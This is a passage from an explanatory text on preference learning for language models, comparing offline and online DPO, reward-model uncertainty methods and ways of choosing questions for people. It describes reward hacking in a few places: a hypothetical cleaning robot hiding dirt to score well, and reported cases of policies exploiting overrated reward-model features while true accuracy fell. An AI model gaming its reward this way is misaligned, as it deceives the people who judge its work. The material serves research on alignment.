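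A neural network can't set each response's probability separately, so the probabilities of unseen responses depend on how it generalises. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, one of which lies halfway between the other two. Suppose these are a short, a medium and a long summary, each with a starting probability of one third, and people prefer the medium one to the short one. A simple model that learns "longer is better" from this may end up giving 67% to the long summary, 24% to the medium and 9% to the short. The preferred summary has become less probable, and most of the probability has gone to one that nobody judged. This extrapolation is correct if people do like long summaries best, but if they don't, the data contain nothing to prevent the error.

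### The same loss with stored and fresh responses

Comparisons between DPO and ordinary RLHF usually change the loss, the data and the training method at once. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) changed only where the responses came from and used the IPO loss throughout. Like Gao and colleagues, they replaced human raters with a large model. This 11-billion-parameter model relabelled four public datasets: one of summaries, two of conversations testing helpfulness and harmlessness, and one of side-by-side votes from Chat Arena.

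The offline policy trained on these relabelled pairs. For the online policy, Tang and colleagues first used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which predicts which of two responses will win. The policy then kept generating two new responses to each prompt and training on the smaller model's choice between them. The large model never compared new responses during training, so the online policy received no new "human" labels.

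Tang and colleagues measured performance by having the large model compare each policy's responses with those of a fixed, strong policy. As KL divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell for both methods, as over-optimisation predicts. But the online policy generally won more often at the same divergence, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets, by a clear margin for summaries and helpfulness and a smaller one for the other two. The comparison slightly favoured offline training, because the researchers tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths for it but only one setting for online training.

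They then tested five explanations.

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh responses cover more ground | Train offline on everything the online run had generated, in shuffled order | Little improvement, except on Chat Arena |
| The stored responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs from the final online policy, labelled by the large model | The win rate stayed low |
| The preference model ranks responses more accurately than a policy does | Compare ranking accuracy with the quality of the responses | The preference model was more accurate, but better ranking did not go with better writing |
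| The loss is at fault because it pushes rejected responses down | Use a loss that only imitates the winning response | The gap remained, except on Chat Arena |
| The policy is too small | Increase it from 770 million parameters to 3 and 11 billion | The gap narrowed slowly |

The most surprising result is that shuffling the saved data removed most of the advantage. In its original order, the data would have reproduced the online run exactly, since the policy would have made the same updates. After shuffling, the policy received the same pairs at times when it was unlikely to write anything like them. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the responses don't have to come from the very latest policy. Coverage still matters somewhat, since with the imitation loss, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training.

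High-quality responses did not help when they were far from what the starting policy would write. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy. Pairing responses from the starting policy with responses from the online policy at step 800 gave better results than pairing responses from the online policy at steps 800 and 4,000, but it did not consistently beat using the original datasets. Those datasets were already close to the starting policy because Tang and colleagues had first trained that policy to imitate them.

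The offline policies ranked the stored pairs correctly 60 to 70% of the time. The online policies stayed slightly below 50% but wrote better responses. The preferred stored responses became less probable in all the runs, most of all in offline training. Much of the probability was therefore moving to responses outside the dataset, as in the example of the three summaries. When an online policy makes an unfamiliar response more probable, that response soon appears in a training pair and the preference model judges it, whereas offline training uses only the stored pairs and has no such check.

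### What the data has to cover

Song and colleagues turn this into a condition on the data. A dataset drawn from the starting policy covers another policy $\pi$ if, for some constant $C$,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y.$$

A small $C$ means that whatever $\pi$ tends to write, the starting policy writes reasonably often too, so errors in the learned reward would have shown up in the data. Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO need this to hold for every policy that training could produce (global coverage). Without it, neither method is guaranteed to reach any level of performance. If training could produce, for every possible response, a policy that always gives that response, then the starting policy must give every response a probability of at least $1/C$. $C$ must then be at least the number of possible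 responses, which has more than 400 digits for 100-token responses and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

RLHF with a reward model and a KL penalty needs coverage only for policies within a certain divergence of the starting policy (local coverage). If the reward model's scores always lie between $-R$ and $R$, the starting policy earns at least $-R$ and pays no penalty. A policy that has moved $K$ nats away earns at most $R - \beta K$. Moving that far can pay off only if

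$$R - \beta K \ge -R, \quad \text{that is,} \quad K \le \frac{2R}{\beta}.$$

The divergence in the penalty, often called the reverse KL, is an average over the current policy's responses, so estimating it requires fresh samples from that policy. Nine out of ten samples from policy B in the table would be invented summaries, and the penalty would be large. DPO is derived from the same penalised objective, but it applies the penalty only to stored responses, where policy B looks no worse than policy A.

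These samples need no labels or reward-model scores. Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO, trains on stored pairs with the DPO loss and adds a reverse KL penalty estimated from fresh responses. On a summarisation task, it raised a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% and lowered the divergence from 45 to 27 nats. With 2.8 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. Full RLHF still did better, so the penalty accounts for only part of the gap.

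The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because $C$ can be huge even when the divergence is modest. Policy B is only 12 nats away, yet it makes one response 900,000 times as probable. The failure of Tang and colleagues' shuffled data doesn't contradict the coverage argument, because that dataset covered the responses the online policy wrote during training, which may be quite different from those an offline policy comes to produce.

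### The argument that fresh outputs add nothing

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) challenges the idea that fresh responses have any value of their own. It starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that processing data can't add information about its source. A reward model's labels for fresh responses therefore can't add any information about people's preferences to what the original comparisons contained.

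They also prove that, under idealised conditions, online and offline training end up at the same policy. In the simplest version, the penalty keeps the policy's responses varied instead of holding it near a starting policy, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy for a reward $r$ then gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, so for any two responses

$$\log \pi(A) - \log \pi(B) = r(A) - r(B).$$

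The reward model and its best policy therefore make identical predictions about which response people will prefer, so they fit the data equally well. If every reward function the reward model can represent has a matching policy the language model can represent, and vice versa, then the reward model that fits the comparisons best corresponds to the policy that fits them best. RLHF finds this reward model first and converts it into a policy, while direct training fits the policy to the comparisons. For example, if 73% of people prefer A to B, RLHF learns a reward difference of 1 and makes A 2.7 times as probable as B, and direct training produces the same ratio.

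The theorem assumes that both procedures find the exact optimum. If training uses a starting policy and a KL penalty, the theorem also requires that the language model can represent the best of all possible policies. The condition that the reward and policy classes match is close to normal practice, because developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy and replace only the last layer.

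Experiments under nearly these conditions did not come out equal. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise posts from stored human comparisons, using the DPO loss for both methods. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and the best and worst became a training pair. GPT-4o then compared the results with summaries written by people. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, averaged over three runs:

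| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 26.2% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2% |
| Online DPO from the starting policy | 56.1% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% |

One online round takes as many steps as one offline pass, so extra training steps don't explain the difference. The run in the last row started from a policy already trained on every comparison, yet a reward model trained on those same comparisons improved it by almost ten points.

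Swamy and colleagues agree that the KL penalty contributes to the gap, but their two methods used the same form of regularisation and still differed. To test whether redundant samples simply make optimisation easier, they nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training, and the win rate barely changed. In another experiment, the starting policy generated all the stored responses and GPT-4o labelled them. One online round from the starting policy did no better than offline DPO, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding about nearby data, but a further round from the offline policy still helped.

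### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

The one explanation their tests did not rule out is that a good judge is simpler to learn than a good writer. For example, you can judge a route through a maze just by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to walk through the maze you have to know the right turn at every junction. Learning all those turns from comparisons takes far more data.

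The reward model learns the simple rule, and reinforcement learning then computes a policy for it without further human data. Swamy and colleagues argue that this narrows the search to policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas DPO has to search among all policies. The equivalence theorem still holds, since each reward has a matching policy, but one may be harder to learn than the other from a limited dataset. A policy writes one token at a time, and the probability it gives to the next token has to reflect how good all the possible continuations are.

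They offer some evidence that this applies to summaries. When a reward model was used to pick the best of several summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one brought no clear improvement. They also predicted that online training would lose its advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. With two-word summaries, offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further online round raised this only to 23.2%. They then rewarded summaries for matching the wording of a hidden reference, so that a perfect judge would have to know the reference word for word and could therefore write it out. Online training did not help on this task.

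The two-word experiment is the better test. A reward model can hardly learn to match hidden text, and any method that relies on a poor reward model will lose its advantage, however hard or easy the writing is. Another prediction, that the gap should vanish once there are enough comparisons to teach the policy directly, remains open. The gap stayed at 10 to 12 points at every dataset size tested.

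The strongest objection comes from *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Earlier work had found that the reward implied by a DPO policy ranks unfamiliar responses less accurately than a separate reward model does. Swamy and colleagues found the same for familiar responses, and argue that this is because the policy has to learn the harder task of generating good responses. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can learn to rank responses accurately without learning to generate correct ones. If a starting policy solves a problem once in a billion attempts, training can make its implied reward two points higher for every correct answer than for any wrong one (with $\beta = 1$), while its chance of producing a correct answer rises to only about seven in a billion.

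They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a network that visit every point exactly once. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. A DPO-style model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but it never produced a correct route.

Razin and colleagues instead blame the DPO-style models' reliance on particular words. They trained separate reward models and DPO-style models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement, then tested them on reworded versions. The separate reward models still ranked every pair correctly, while the DPO-style models got about 2% right. A separate reward model scores the network's internal representation of a whole response, which tends to reflect its meaning. A DPO-style model's implied reward is computed from the probabilities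 of individual tokens, so raising the score of one phrase can lower the score of another with the same meaning.

This removes one piece of support for the explanation, but it doesn't show that writing is as easy to learn as judging. Tang and colleagues' offline policies ranked responses well but wrote poor ones, and a model that recognises correct routes but can't produce any is an extreme case of the same pattern.

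Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, support the claim that rewards take less data to learn. In their constructed task, the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error of a suitably designed reward model shrinks like $k \log d / n$, while that of DPO shrinks like $d/n$. If 10 features out of 1,000 matter, $k \log d$ is about 69 and $d$ is 1,000, so DPO needs roughly 14 times as many comparisons, ignoring constants. The task has only two tokens, and the method for fitting the reward exploits the task's structure. In small experiments with a 774-million-parameter model and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, separate reward models also ranked responses better than DPO when data was scarce.

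Shi and colleagues confirm that RLHF and DPO are equivalent when the reward and policy classes match. They also show that, with unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can represent people's preferences but the policy can't represent the best behaviour. The reverse holds if only the reward model is too limited. This helps explain why published comparisons of the two methods disagree.

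### What only new judgements can add

Later work mostly confirms the advantage of fresh responses. *Humanline* (2025) summarises earlier comparisons with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the most common reinforcement learning method in RLHF. Online DPO closes much of the gap between offline DPO and PPO, while PPO trained on static data performs about as well as offline DPO. The source of the responses seems to matter more than the choice of loss. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that offline DPO was beaten by a wide margin by both online DPO and a "semi-online" version that updates the response-writing model only every few steps.

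Some of those tasks had answers that a program can check. Because a program can correctly judge every new mathematical answer, online training on these tasks adds new information as well as training the policy on responses it is likely to generate. The experiments of Tang and colleagues and of Swamy and colleagues added no new judgements. Their online advantage comes entirely from optimisation, since the policy trains on its own likely responses and a reward model makes better use of the existing comparisons, and a developer can get both benefits from an old dataset.

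Training on fresh outputs does not correct the reward model. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the small preference model agreed with the large one less and less often as the online policy moved away from the original data, and the policy eventually got worse. Online training can even do worse than offline training if the reward model is bad enough. *CroCo* (2026) describes such a case, in which a 9-billion-parameter model was trained for Danish with an external reward model. Offline DPO improved the model's average score by about 0.6 within 200 steps, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting score. The paper's explanation is that the online policy kept finding and exploiting features that the reward model overrated. The offline policy learned from the same reward model's labels, but its new outputs were not scored during training. The result covers only one model and one language,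 but it is consistent with over-optimisation.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses a version of DPO that collects new judgements on each batch of the policy's own responses. With a fixed dataset of $n$ comparisons, the error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ again measures how poorly the data covers the best policy, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. With new judgements, a first batch of about $C$ comparisons is enough to move the policy towards better responses. The next batch comes from this improved policy and covers the best policy more closely, which lowers $C$.

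Fresh judgements also help when neither the reward model nor the policy can represent people's preferences exactly. A limited model trained on old comparisons fits preferences best near the old responses, just as a straight line can fit a short stretch of a curve but not all of it. New comparisons let the model fit preferences near the policy's current responses. Shi and colleagues prove that when the reward model and policy classes match but are both limited, online DPO with true preferences on fresh responses can beat both RLHF and offline DPO. If only the policy is too limited, they show that fresh judgements may not close the gap to RLHF.

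To measure how much new judgements contribute, researchers have to vary when the judgements are collected and count how many each method needs. Christiano and colleagues did this for an agent in 2017, when they collected all its comparisons at the start of training, and Asghari and colleagues did it for language models in 2026.

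## How an agent represents what it does not know about the reward

New judgements help most where the agent knows least about the reward. An ordinary reward model gives each behaviour a single score, which doesn't show how much evidence supports it. An agent can instead consider several candidate rewards and track how plausible each one is.

### Bayes' rule with two candidate rewards

The agent starts with a prior, the probability it gives each candidate reward before hearing an answer. It also needs a likelihood, the probability that a person would give this answer if the candidate were right, which usually comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the results to add up to one:

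$$P(r_k \mid \text{answer}) = \frac{P(r_k)\,P(\text{answer} \mid r_k)}{\sum_j P(r_j)\,P(\text{answer} \mid r_j)}.$$

The result is the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next answer.

Suppose the cleaning robot considers only two possible rewards, "looks clean" and "is clean". Both give 5 points for sweeping. For pushing dirt under a cupboard, "looks clean" gives 7 points and "is clean" gives −4. The robot starts out 80% sure of "looks clean". The manager then compares the two behaviours and picks sweeping. This answer had a 12% chance under "looks clean" and a nearly 100% chance under "is clean". Multiplying these chances by the starting probabilities of 80% and 20% gives about 0.095 and 0.2, so the probability of "is clean" rises to 68%.

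| Times the manager has picked sweeping | "Looks clean" | "Is clean" | Expected reward for hiding dirt | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 32% | 68% | −0.4 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 5% | 95% | −3.4 | 2.5 |

The uncertainty rises after the first answer, because it contradicts the candidate reward the robot had favoured, and falls after the second. If the manager had compared two ways of sweeping that each reward scores equally, the probabilities would have stayed at 80% and 20%.

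When a neural network represents the reward, every setting of its parameters is a candidate reward, so the agent can't check each one. Researchers approximate the posterior with a limited number of plausible rewards or a distribution with a simple shape.

### Ensembles

The most common approximation is an ensemble of several reward models trained from different random weights. Researchers often train each member on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons repeat and about a third are left out. The members give similar scores where data is plentiful, but elsewhere their scores still depend on their starting weights. The average score $\mu$ serves as the estimated reward, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ as the uncertainty.

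Full ensembles take up a lot of memory. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten separate reward models with 2 billion parameters each take up about 90 gigabytes, while ten small output layers, or heads, on one shared and frozen model take up 9.34 gigabytes. But the heads can differ only in how they weight the shared model's features, so if that model doesn't represent the difference between two responses, none of the heads can detect it.

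Small ensembles also measure uncertainty poorly. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) that with $K$ members, the estimated variance typically has a relative error of $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$. The error is 71% with five members, and reducing it to 10% takes 201 members.

Because the scores' starting point is arbitrary, an ensemble can also look very uncertain when its members agree. If one member scores two responses 5 and 3 while another scores them 105 and 103, the scores are far apart, but both members put the first response 2 points ahead. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for language models, prevents this problem with a training penalty that keeps every member's scores centred on zero.

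### Epistemic neural networks

An epistemic neural network takes an extra input, called an index, and returns a different plausible reward for each value of it. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) write this reward as $r(x,y \mid z)$, where $z$ is the index. Before training, picking $z$ at random amounts to drawing a reward from the prior. Training then fits the rewards for all indices to the comparisons, with a penalty for moving the parameters away from their starting values. The penalty keeps the rewards diverse.

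An ensemble is a simple case in which the index picks the member. Asghari and colleagues built an ensemble of 100 members into a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Index 0 gives the main estimate. For each index from 1 to 100, the model adds in the outputs of two small networks, a prior network whose random weights never change and a partner network that learns from the comparisons.

The prior networks create disagreement everywhere, and training removes it where there is evidence. In a simplified example without the main estimate, the comparisons put a familiar response at 5. Two prior networks give it 3 and −2, so their partners learn to add 2 and 7, and both totals come to 5. For an unfamiliar response, the prior networks might give −1 and 4. The partners have not been trained on any comparison that would make them cancel this difference, so the totals remain different.

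All 100 members share the large model, so they add well under 5% to its parameters. But sharing it also means they represent uncertainty only in the heads. Asghari and colleagues suggest modeling uncertainty deeper in the reward model in future work.

### Updating a belief one answer at a time

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) introduces Preference EKF, a method that stays closer to Bayes' rule. It represents the agent's belief about the parameters as a bell-shaped distribution with a mean and a covariance matrix. The matrix records how uncertain each parameter is and how the uncertainties are related, but it soon becomes too large. Zhou and Biyik's network has only two hidden layers of 64 units, yet the 4,096 connections between those layers alone would need a matrix of about 17 million entries.

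They therefore let the parameters vary in only 200 directions, which reduces the matrix to 40,000 entries. To find these directions, they train the network briefly on eight comparisons, save its parameters at 200 points along the way and extract the main directions in which they changed. After that, an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm widely used in robotics to track something from noisy measurements, processes each new answer in three steps:

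- It uses the current mean to predict the answer with the Bradley–Terry formula, which it replaces with a straight line near that mean.
- It moves the mean in proportion to the gap between the predicted and the actual answer, and moves it furthest in directions that are still uncertain.
- It reduces the uncertainty in the directions that the answer was informative about.

The filter doesn't have to revisit old answers, whereas an ensemble has to keep training on all of them. The agent can also draw any number of plausible rewards from the belief.

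Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour that includes simulated running robots, a hand twirling a pen and maze navigation. For each task, a program answered 60 questions, getting roughly 5 to 15% wrong. Preference EKF predicted new answers clearly better than a five-member ensemble and took about a fifth of the time. It did about as well as a method that samples many settings of the network's last layer, but took 12 minutes instead of 780. Across all the tasks, these two methods were also the best calibrated, meaning that their predicted probabilities came closest to how often the answers occurred. If a method is well calibrated, answers it gives a 70% chance occur about 70% of the time.

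Despite these gains, policies trained on the learned rewards performed about equally well whichever method had produced the rewards. Questions chosen using Preference EKF's uncertainty were also not significantly better than random ones. The method is sensitive to the amount of noise the user assumes, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether it would work for reward models the size of large language models.

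*RewardUQ* compares two kinds of ensemble with two other methods for representing reward uncertainty, using datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. No method was clearly best, and the size and earlier training of the starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the starting model frozen did well if it was already a reward model and worse if it was a general language model. The paper evaluates accuracy and calibration, but not the policies that would result.

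### Rewards that the data cannot tell apart

Some uncertainty remains no matter how many comparisons people make. Suppose the robot's reward is $w_1$ points for a floor with no visible dirt plus $w_2$ points for no hidden dirt. In every clip so far, the floor has been either clean everywhere or dirty everywhere. The comparisons then determine only the sum $w_1 + w_2$. If the sum is 4, the weights could be 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 0 and 4, and all three pairs predict every answer equally well. But a robot that hides all its dirt earns 4, 2 or 0 points, depending on which pair is right. Liu and colleagues state the general rule that comparisons can identify only those aspects of the weights that affect differences in reward between the options compared.

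An exact posterior would keep all these candidates in the same proportions as the prior, but an ensemble may lose them. A common training penalty pulls the weights towards zero, which favours 2 and 2, the pair with the smallest sum of squares among those that add up to 4. Every member then converges to this pair, and the ensemble shows no uncertainty about hidden dirt. Dwaracherla and colleagues avoid this by pulling each member towards its own random starting weights, so that it keeps its initial difference between $w_1$ and $w_2$. To find out which weights are right, the manager has to judge a floor that looks clean but has dirt under the cupboard.

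### Errors that every member shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that disagreement among an ensemble's members can't reveal an error they all make. Suppose five reward models all score a response 7. Its true quality may be 7, so that they are all right, or 4, so that they are all 3 points too high. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on the scores alone can distinguish the two. Distinguishing them takes outside evidence, such as a person's judgement or a test of whether the answer is correct.

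They also calculate what happens when errors are partly shared. If each of $J$ members has errors with variance $v$ and the average correlation between members is $\rho$, then

$$\text{variance of the average's error} = v\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right), \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = v\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho).$$

Disagreement here means the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. For four members and $v = 1$, the formulas give:

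| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two quantities always add up to $v$. As the members' errors become more alike, their average gets less accurate while the ensemble appears more certain.

In Afrin and Shihab's experiments, four real models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to the middle row. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than two. But they measured the errors against another learned model, and noise in that model can't be distinguished from an error that all the others share, so the true figure may be higher than 1.5.

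Averaging an ensemble of reward models helps with independent errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members are unbiased, the shortfall in true reward shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ members, so halving it takes four times as many members. But reward models tuned from the same base model often share mistakes, and averaging doesn't remove those.

Using different base models isn't always enough either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve maths problems from the average rating of four evaluators, each from a different model family. One evaluator was the model being trained, but the other three were separate and frozen. The model's accuracy improved at first and then fell, while the average rating kept rising.

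### When no candidate is right

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the candidates the agent considers, even if the true reward is not one of them. Suppose the robot considers two rewards, one that scores sweeping 2 points above hiding dirt and one that scores it 2 points below. The manager cares about noise, which neither reward includes, and happens to pick sweeping in 60 of 100 comparisons.

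Each choice of sweeping multiplies the odds in favour of the pro-sweeping reward by 7.4, and each choice of hiding divides them by 7.4. If the robot starts with even odds and the manager picks sweeping 60% of the time, the odds reach 55 to one after ten answers and about $2 \times 10^{17}$ to one after 100. The robot is then practically certain of a reward that predicts the manager will pick sweeping 88% of the time, so the extra answers have made it more confident without improving its prediction.

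Comparing the predictions with new answers would expose this error, but it wouldn't help with behaviour that nobody has judged or dirt that the manager can't see.

Zhou and Biyik had a similar problem when they used preference labels from a crowd of human annotators. None of the five methods predicted the annotators' answers well. Zhou and Biyik suggest this is probably because the annotators wanted different things, which a belief centred on one reward can't represent.

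### Subtracting or adding the uncertainty

An agent can use the same estimate of uncertainty to avoid unfamiliar behaviour or to seek it out. Hahami and colleagues derive a formula for each, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty and the belief about a behaviour's reward is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$r_{\text{pessimistic}} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}, \qquad r_{\text{optimistic}} = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

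The pessimistic formula comes from imagining an opponent who chooses the reward's distribution to hurt the agent, but incurs a penalty of $\beta$ for every nat of divergence from the agent's belief. The best policy multiplies a response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the optimistic formula comes from averaging this factor over all plausible rewards. High rewards dominate the average. Other researchers subtract or add the uncertainty multiplied by a coefficient that they tune by experiment.

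With $\beta = 1$, the two formulas lead the cleaning robot to different choices:

| Behaviour | Mean | Standard deviation | Pessimistic reward | Optimistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping | 5 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Vacuuming | 4 | 2 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Hiding dirt | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 10.5 |

The robot would hide dirt if it went by the mean reward estimate alone. With a fixed dataset, it should subtract the uncertainty from the mean, which leads it to sweep instead. The subtraction is needed because the optimiser selects behaviour with a high score, large overestimates are most likely where the uncertainty is large, and no new answers will correct them.

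If people will judge what the robot does next, it can add the uncertainty to its reward estimate. It then tries hiding dirt, the manager rejects this, and the score falls. Next it tries vacuuming. If vacuuming is worth 8 points, the robot learns this, whereas a pessimistic robot would have kept sweeping. Optimism makes sense only if the judgement comes soon and a bad attempt does little harm. A developer can therefore add the uncertainty while collecting comparisons in a simulator and subtract it before releasing the robot into an office. Later experiments show that such exploration bonuses can fail in language models even with fresh feedback.

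Both formulas also depend on the shape of the belief. Before the manager's first answer in the earlier example, hiding dirt was worth 7 points with a probability of 80% and −4 with a probability of 20%. The pessimistic formula gives −4.9, which is lower than both possible rewards. The exact expression, $-\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$, gives −2.4. It approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the lowest plausible reward as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero. Some researchers use the lowest reward directly by taking the minimum score in an ensemble, but Hahami and colleagues note that this can do worse than the plain mean if the ensemble has few members or they are too similar.

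If every member overrates hiding dirt by the same amount, $\sigma$ is close to zero and both formulas give roughly $\mu$. Subtracting $\sigma$ then won't keep the robot from hiding dirt, and adding it won't give the robot more reason to have the behaviour judged.

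## How an agent chooses which questions to ask people

An agent can use its uncertainty about the reward to choose what to do, which determines what clips exist, and to choose which of those clips to show a person. Many systems use it only for the second choice. In the 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues, the policy pursued the highest predicted reward. A separate program then drew ten times as many pairs of clips as people would see and kept the pairs on which three reward models disagreed most. If the cleaning robot never goes near the cupboard, no method of picking pairs will produce a clip of it hiding dirt there.

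### Disagreement and information gain

The formula that scores possible questions is the acquisition function, and the simplest one measures disagreement. For clips A and B, let $p_k$ be the chance, according to reward model $k$ in an ensemble of $K$, that a person prefers A, and let $\bar p$ be the average of these predictions. The disagreement is their variance:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-\bar p)^2.$$

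Expected information gain measures how much the answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty about the reward. It uses the entropy $H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome:

$$I = H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k).$$

The first term is how unpredictable the answer is to the agent now. The second is how unpredictable it would still be if the agent knew which reward was right, so subtracting it removes the noise in people's answers. With two equally plausible reward models, the formulas give:

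| Predicted chance that A wins | Average | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| 40% and 60% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.03 bits |
| 1% and 21% | 11% | 0.01 | 0.09 bits |
| 10% and 90% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |

Three of these questions have an average prediction of 50%, so a program that looked only for the least predictable answer would rate them equally, even though the answer to the first would provide no information. The models disagree by the same amount on the second and third questions, but the third provides about three times as much information because an unexpected answer of A would be 21 times as probable under one model as under the other.

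According to Zhou and Biyik, disagreement is the most common choice for neural networks, while information gain is the leading method for small reward models. Estimating information gain well requires many plausible reward functions, which take a lot of computation to produce for a large network.

### Questions people can answer

A question that a robot rates as informative can still be too hard for a person to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that has to learn how fast to reach for plates, given only that the right speed lies between 0 and 10 metres per second. An older method, volume removal, tries to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible with each answer. It therefore cuts the range in half by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, two speeds that few people could tell apart.

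For two clips, the volume-removal score is $1-P(A)^2-P(B)^2$, where $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ are the robot's predicted chances of each answer. The score is highest when the two chances are equal, whatever the reason. Bıyık and colleagues point out that two identical clips therefore get the highest possible score, although the answer can't teach the robot anything. They argue that the method works in practice only because the search for the best question usually gets stuck on a different question.

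Information gain avoids this problem. Suppose a person's reward falls by one point for every metre per second away from their ideal speed. Asking them to compare 4.9 m/s with 5.1 m/s then yields about 0.007 bits, because even someone with a firm preference picks the better speed only 55% of the time. Asking them to compare 2 m/s with 8 m/s yields about 0.76 bits. Volume removal scores these two questions equally because the robot predicts an even split on both.

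Bıyık and colleagues tested the two methods on four simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing an object into a basket. With information gain, the agent found the true reward in fewer questions, and the simulated users made fewer mistakes, especially early on. An "about equal" option reduced mistakes further.

Fifteen people tested the methods on two of the simulated tasks, and 12 people tested them on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. But the information-gain method depends on a model of how people choose, and if that model is wrong about what people find difficult, the robot will still ask hard questions.

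### What an answer is worth

An easy, informative question may still be useless. The value of information is how much better the agent expects to do after hearing the answer:

$$\mathrm{VOI}(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}[R(\pi)\mid q]\Big]-\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}[R(\pi)].$$

Here $q$ is the answer to question $Q$, and $R(\pi)$ is the total reward of policy $\pi$. In the first term, the agent chooses its policy after learning the answer, and in the second it chooses before.

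Suppose the cleaning robot finds a box of old papers beside the bin. The manager may value them as records, value them as keepsakes or consider them clutter, and the robot considers these three reward functions equally likely. Keeping the box (action A) is right under the first two, and throwing it away (action B) is right under the third. The right action earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The robot can ask one question, and the manager always answers correctly.

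| | Ask nothing | "Do you want them as records?" | "Are they clutter?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.918 bits | 0.918 bits |
| After a yes (chance 1/3) | – | Keep the box; pays 1 | Throw it away; pays 1 |
| After a no (chance 2/3) | – | Either action; pays 1/2 on average | Keep the box; pays 1 |
| Expected payoff | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Value of information | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

Both questions single out one of three possible rewards, so they have the same information gain. But the question about clutter settles whether the robot should keep the box, while the question about records leaves the expected payoff at 2/3 because it mostly helps the robot distinguish between two reasons for keeping it.

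The formula scores each question as if it were the last, so it can give a useful question a score of zero. If the robot asked about records, got the answer no and then asked about keepsakes, it would also reach a payoff of 1. Scoring questions correctly would require planning the whole sequence.

Even the one-step version is rarely practical, because the agent would have to update its reward estimate and recompute the best policy for every possible answer to every possible question. Christiano and colleagues called the value of information the ideal criterion but left it to future work.

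### Learning only what changes behaviour

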